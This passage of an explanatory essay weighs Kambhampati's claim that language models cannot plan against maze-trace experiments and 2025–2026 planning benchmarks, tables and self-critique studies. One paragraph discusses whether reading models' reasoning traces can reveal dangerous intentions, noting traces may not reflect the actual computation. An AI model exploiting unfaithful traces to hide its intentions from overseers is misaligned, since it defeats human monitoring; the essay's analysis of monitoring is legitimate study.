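In the small models, a log about the wrong maze raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, slightly more than the right log did. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the random-wall experiment with a different random starting point and, separately, with a different shuffle of the logs. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness in the logs.

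The models trained on correct logs did not always produce valid ones either. On random-wall mazes, 81.1% of correct solutions came with a valid log. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid log fell to 43.4%. The model trained on loop-free mazes showed no such decline.

The best counter-evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, in the last three rows of the table. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, by almost 23 points on long corridors, and swapped traces did no better than no trace on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results "largely consistent" with their main finding, but that description is hard to accept. They warn that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes. But o1 and R1 also started from models trained on enormous amounts of text, so Qwen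 is the closer comparison.

Work on arithmetic supports the same conclusion. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers removed everything except numbers and symbols from models' traces, and performance barely changed. They concluded that a trace mainly stores intermediate results. Kambhampati would expect the wording to be dispensable, but the models did use the numbers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that a trace carries the state of a computation from one step to the next, even if its English reading does not explain that computation.

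Evidence from larger reasoning models is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the thinking steps had minimal effect on the answer, which leaves a large share that did matter. Kambhampati's group accepts that reasoning traces can sometimes be meaningful, but argues that they need not be, and that readers shouldn't trust an answer because its trace looks sensible.

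### Does "mumbling" predict anything different from "reasoning"?

The two accounts lead to different predictions about traces. If a trace is a derivation, replacing it with an irrelevant one should lower accuracy, and easy problems should need short traces. On Kambhampati's account, irrelevant traces can help, and a trace's length depends on how familiar the problem is. The results from the small maze models fit his account on both points. When the researchers gave one of these models 100 grids with open space between start and goal, it solved only 5. In many of the other cases, it filled its context window with search steps and never reached an answer. The Qwen results fit his account much less well.

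The difference matters for safety because some researchers hope to catch dangerous intentions by reading models' traces. Kambhampati and colleagues think it unwise to depend on this and recommend checking the model's answers and decisions instead. That is good advice for a plan with stated rules, but many decisions have no verifier, and an imperfect trace may still be worth reading in those cases.

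The two accounts are much harder to tell apart on whether the model can plan. A meaningless trace would not show that no reasoning took place, because a model could reason in its internal calculations while writing nonsense. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further and argue that imitating step-by-step thought is itself a form of reasoning when it solves new problems. "Approximate retrieval" would be a real rival to that view if it predicted which problems a model will fail. It implies failure on problems far from the training data, but the companies keep that data secret, and a model that reasons imperfectly would also do worse on unfamiliar problems. The random-string test comes closest to separating the two accounts, but it is unclear how o1-preview solved 224 problems written in strings it had never seen if it was retrieving, or why changing the names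 reduced that number from 587 if it was reasoning from the rules.

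## Planning results of 2025 and 2026 against his claims

By September 2024, o1-preview had solved nearly all of PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They posted the first version in November 2025 and have since added newer models.

### 360 new problems

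The three planning researchers generated 45 problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were new, so a model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan.

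The language models were compared with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain. In the "random" columns, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects.

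| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
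| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

OpenAI's earlier models did far worse. GPT-3.5 solved no problems, and GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from April 2025, solved 20 when the problems used ordinary names and none when the names were random. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning.

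Gemini's lead over the best planner depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where the plans are repetitive. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Someone who picked the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253. Gemini was weakest in Sokoban and in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 problems, more than twice as many as Gemini.

The planners also ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek R1, another model in the study, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. These computing requirements alone are reason enough not to replace a working planner with a language model on problems like these. But Kambhampati had argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, and these models produced hundreds of valid plans without a verifier correcting them during planning. One of GPT-5's plans for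 the elevator domain had 1,729 steps.

### Renaming after o1

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 6%, GPT-5's by 26% and DeepSeek R1's by 41%. Kambhampati can still point to a gap, but it is far smaller than GPT-4's, whose score had dropped to almost nothing.

Gemini's thinking traces show that it regularly recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is evidence against one possible defense of the retrieval account, that Gemini scored well because it recognized the domains, since it should then have lost more in those it didn't recognize. However, these differences are small and come from single attempts, and in Transport Gemini did better with random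 names.

This check relies on Gemini's traces, which Kambhampati's group considers a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. Gemini might have drawn on familiarity that the traces don't show. But the problems were new, so it could have recalled at most a general method. In Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the goal, which always works but wastes moves. Even with that method, Gemini still had to assemble the moves into a working plan, the part of the task that Kambhampati doubted language models could do.

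Some plain models have also become less dependent on ordinary names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and property names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 with the ordinary names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. The problems were easy, with solutions of at most 10 steps, so the result is weak evidence about harder planning. But it suggests that a plain model can sometimes follow rules written in unfamiliar terms.

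### PlanBench near its ceiling

In mid-2024, no plain model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Google's Gemini 3 Flash now scores 97%. They used 50 problems from each of four PlanBench tasks and averaged three runs.

They also tested a pipeline in which the language model translates the English problem into PDDL and a classical planner solves it. Error messages go back to the model, which can revise its translation within a budget of four rounds. These are the percentages solved with and without the pipeline:

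| PlanBench task | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With pipeline | GPT-5.4 alone | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 99.2 | 99.0 | 21.3 | 90.0 |
| Logistics | 96.8 | 97.5 | 49.3 | 100 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0 | 97.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Logistics, renamed | 97.5 | 97.3 | 7.3 | 100 |

GPT-5.4's scores without the pipeline are surprisingly low, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tested models on pictures of mazes, GPT-5.5's score rose from 15% to 92% when its reasoning setting went from "none" to "low", and GPT-5.4 gained almost as much.

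However, not every recent model has saturated PlanBench. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored below 65% in all three domains when it planned directly, one of which consisted of PlanBench's Mystery problems.

La Malfa and colleagues' scores are also less precise than their decimal places imply. They had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer instead of running VAL. When they repeated the judging on GPT-5.4's own plans, the scores varied by 6 to 10 points.

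GPT-5.4's gains support Kambhampati's advice to combine language models with external tools, although this pipeline divides the work differently from LLM-Modulo. The classical planner does the planning, and the model only has to describe the problem correctly. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from the pipeline because it had almost no errors left to fix.

### Long plans and shortest plans

The evidence on long plans is more favourable to Kambhampati. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor containing one box. The player only has to walk up to the box and keep pushing it in the same direction, so the only difficulty is producing the right number of moves. GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek R1 solved short corridors, but their accuracy dropped once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

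Monti and colleagues suspect that the models lose count of the identical characters that make up the corridor. If a model has probability p of making an error at each step, its chance of completing ℓ steps without an error is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. With a 2% error rate per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time over 25 steps and 13% over 100.

The researchers then let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner. This helped only a little, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong. LLM-Modulo has the same weakness when a language model writes the formal problem, since a verifier can only guarantee that a plan solves the problem as written.

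But the 30-move limit does not apply to all language models. On corridors of length 90 to 100, La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76% without help. Adding the PDDL pipeline cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 20%.

Apple researchers had started a bigger argument over such failures in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Gary Marcus wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the paper strengthened arguments Kambhampati had been making for years. Kambhampati himself was milder, telling Marcus that failing to learn an algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer" for using the models. A critic who reran some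 of the tests found simpler explanations. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the solution was too long to write out and give the correct general algorithm instead. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The critic also objected to inferring a general inability to reason from failures on toy problems. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake, and a sensible person would write a program. This answers the Hanoi result well, but it is less convincing for SokoBench, where some failures involve only a few dozen moves.

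Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however wasteful. Google DeepMind researchers looked at shortest plans instead. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which no tower contained more than one of the blocks named in the goal. The length of the shortest plan is then easy to calculate:

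shortest length = 2 × (blocks to clear away) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In their smallest combined test, for instance, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other. Removing those ten blocks takes 20 actions and joining the two goal blocks takes 2 more, for a total of 22.

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, and still did so when the researchers disguised the blocks as nodes in a graph. The researchers write of "near-perfect precision", but across the whole series with increasing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could interfere with the other, it solved as many problems but found a shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

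The classical planners failed on many of these problems, but they had only 60 seconds each, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa's study. Bohnet and colleagues think Gemini has learned a routine of clearing and stacking that works best when the towers are independent. Kambhampati could reasonably call that a memorized recipe, though a flexible one if it also works on graphs.

### The same model with reasoning switched off

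The newest evidence for Kambhampati's original claim about plain models comes from Bangladesh's national language. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026), in *BANGLAPLAN*, wrote 1,000 everyday problems in Bangla about schedules, journeys and the sharing of resources. About a quarter of them are impossible, and a model that always answered "impossible" would score 25.6%. The table shows some of their October 2026 results, in percent:

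| Model | Reasoning | All problems | Solvable problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | low | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 30.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | off | 3.3 | 4.2 |

No model without reasoning scored above 30.9%. Most of those models are small, but size alone does not explain the gap, because switching on reasoning in Qwen3.5-27B raised its score by 49.4 points. Size matters too, since going from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters without reasoning added 27.6 points. The study included no very large model with reasoning switched off, but GPT-4.1's poor results in Corrêa's study suggest that such a model would still struggle with hard problems.

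These results support Kambhampati's view of models that answer without reasoning first. They also make it harder to treat plain and reasoning models as different kinds of system, since the same parameters can produce either behavior.

GPT-6.1 Sol made 13 mistakes in the entire benchmark. In one, it scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test, although the instructions required a 45-minute wait. It correctly identified 99.6% of the impossible problems. In 2024, o1-preview identified 27% of the impossible problems in Blocksworld, but that is a different task, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the change.

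Masud and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 834 correct answers. Its overall score on the remaining problems rose from 2.4% to 27.1%, but it had mostly learned to answer "impossible", which it did 91% of the time. On solvable problems, its accuracy rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. This is one experiment on one small model, but it shows why Kambhampati distrusts higher scores after fine-tuning.

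### Checking by the model and by a program

Kambhampati and his coauthors wrote in 2024 that language models cannot improve their plans by criticising them. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, found that plain models from that same year could. Their prompt told the model to go through its plan action by action, look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in view, for up to ten rounds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the percentages solved were:

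| Problems | First attempt | Own criticism | Own criticism, five votes | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The benefit of self-criticism depended heavily on the instructions for checking. On a separate set of problems with up to seven blocks, self-criticism raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. When the researchers asked only for a general check instead of verification of each action, the score was just 57.5%. This may partly explain why Stechly and colleagues had found so little benefit with GPT-4.

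Kambhampati was right that such checking is unreliable, because most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model had approved. The researchers also used a validator to choose the examples of good criticism in their best prompt. But the gains on ordinary Blocksworld contradict his stronger claim that self-criticism cannot help. Gemini left more than 60% of the Mystery problems unsolved even with a perfect checker, so its main difficulty there was producing a correct plan.

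Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar division in open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is legal, what state follows it and whether a plan works. They helped little with questions about the problem as a whole, such as which facts can ever become true, or which must become true in every successful plan. Classical planners use this kind of information to guide their search. The result partly supports Kambhampati, but the researchers did not test the much larger models that did best in Corrêa's study.

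Recent work in mathematics offers evidence both of reasoning and of the value of verifiers. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Kambhampati's comparison with Clever Hans doesn't fit, because nobody was steering the model towards the answer with repeated prompts. "Approximate retrieval" could still describe new proofs built from familiar techniques, but it would then also describe much of what mathematicians do. The Xena Project (November 2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer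 can check. Such a check provides the kind of guarantee that Kambhampati wants from a verifier. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers catch.
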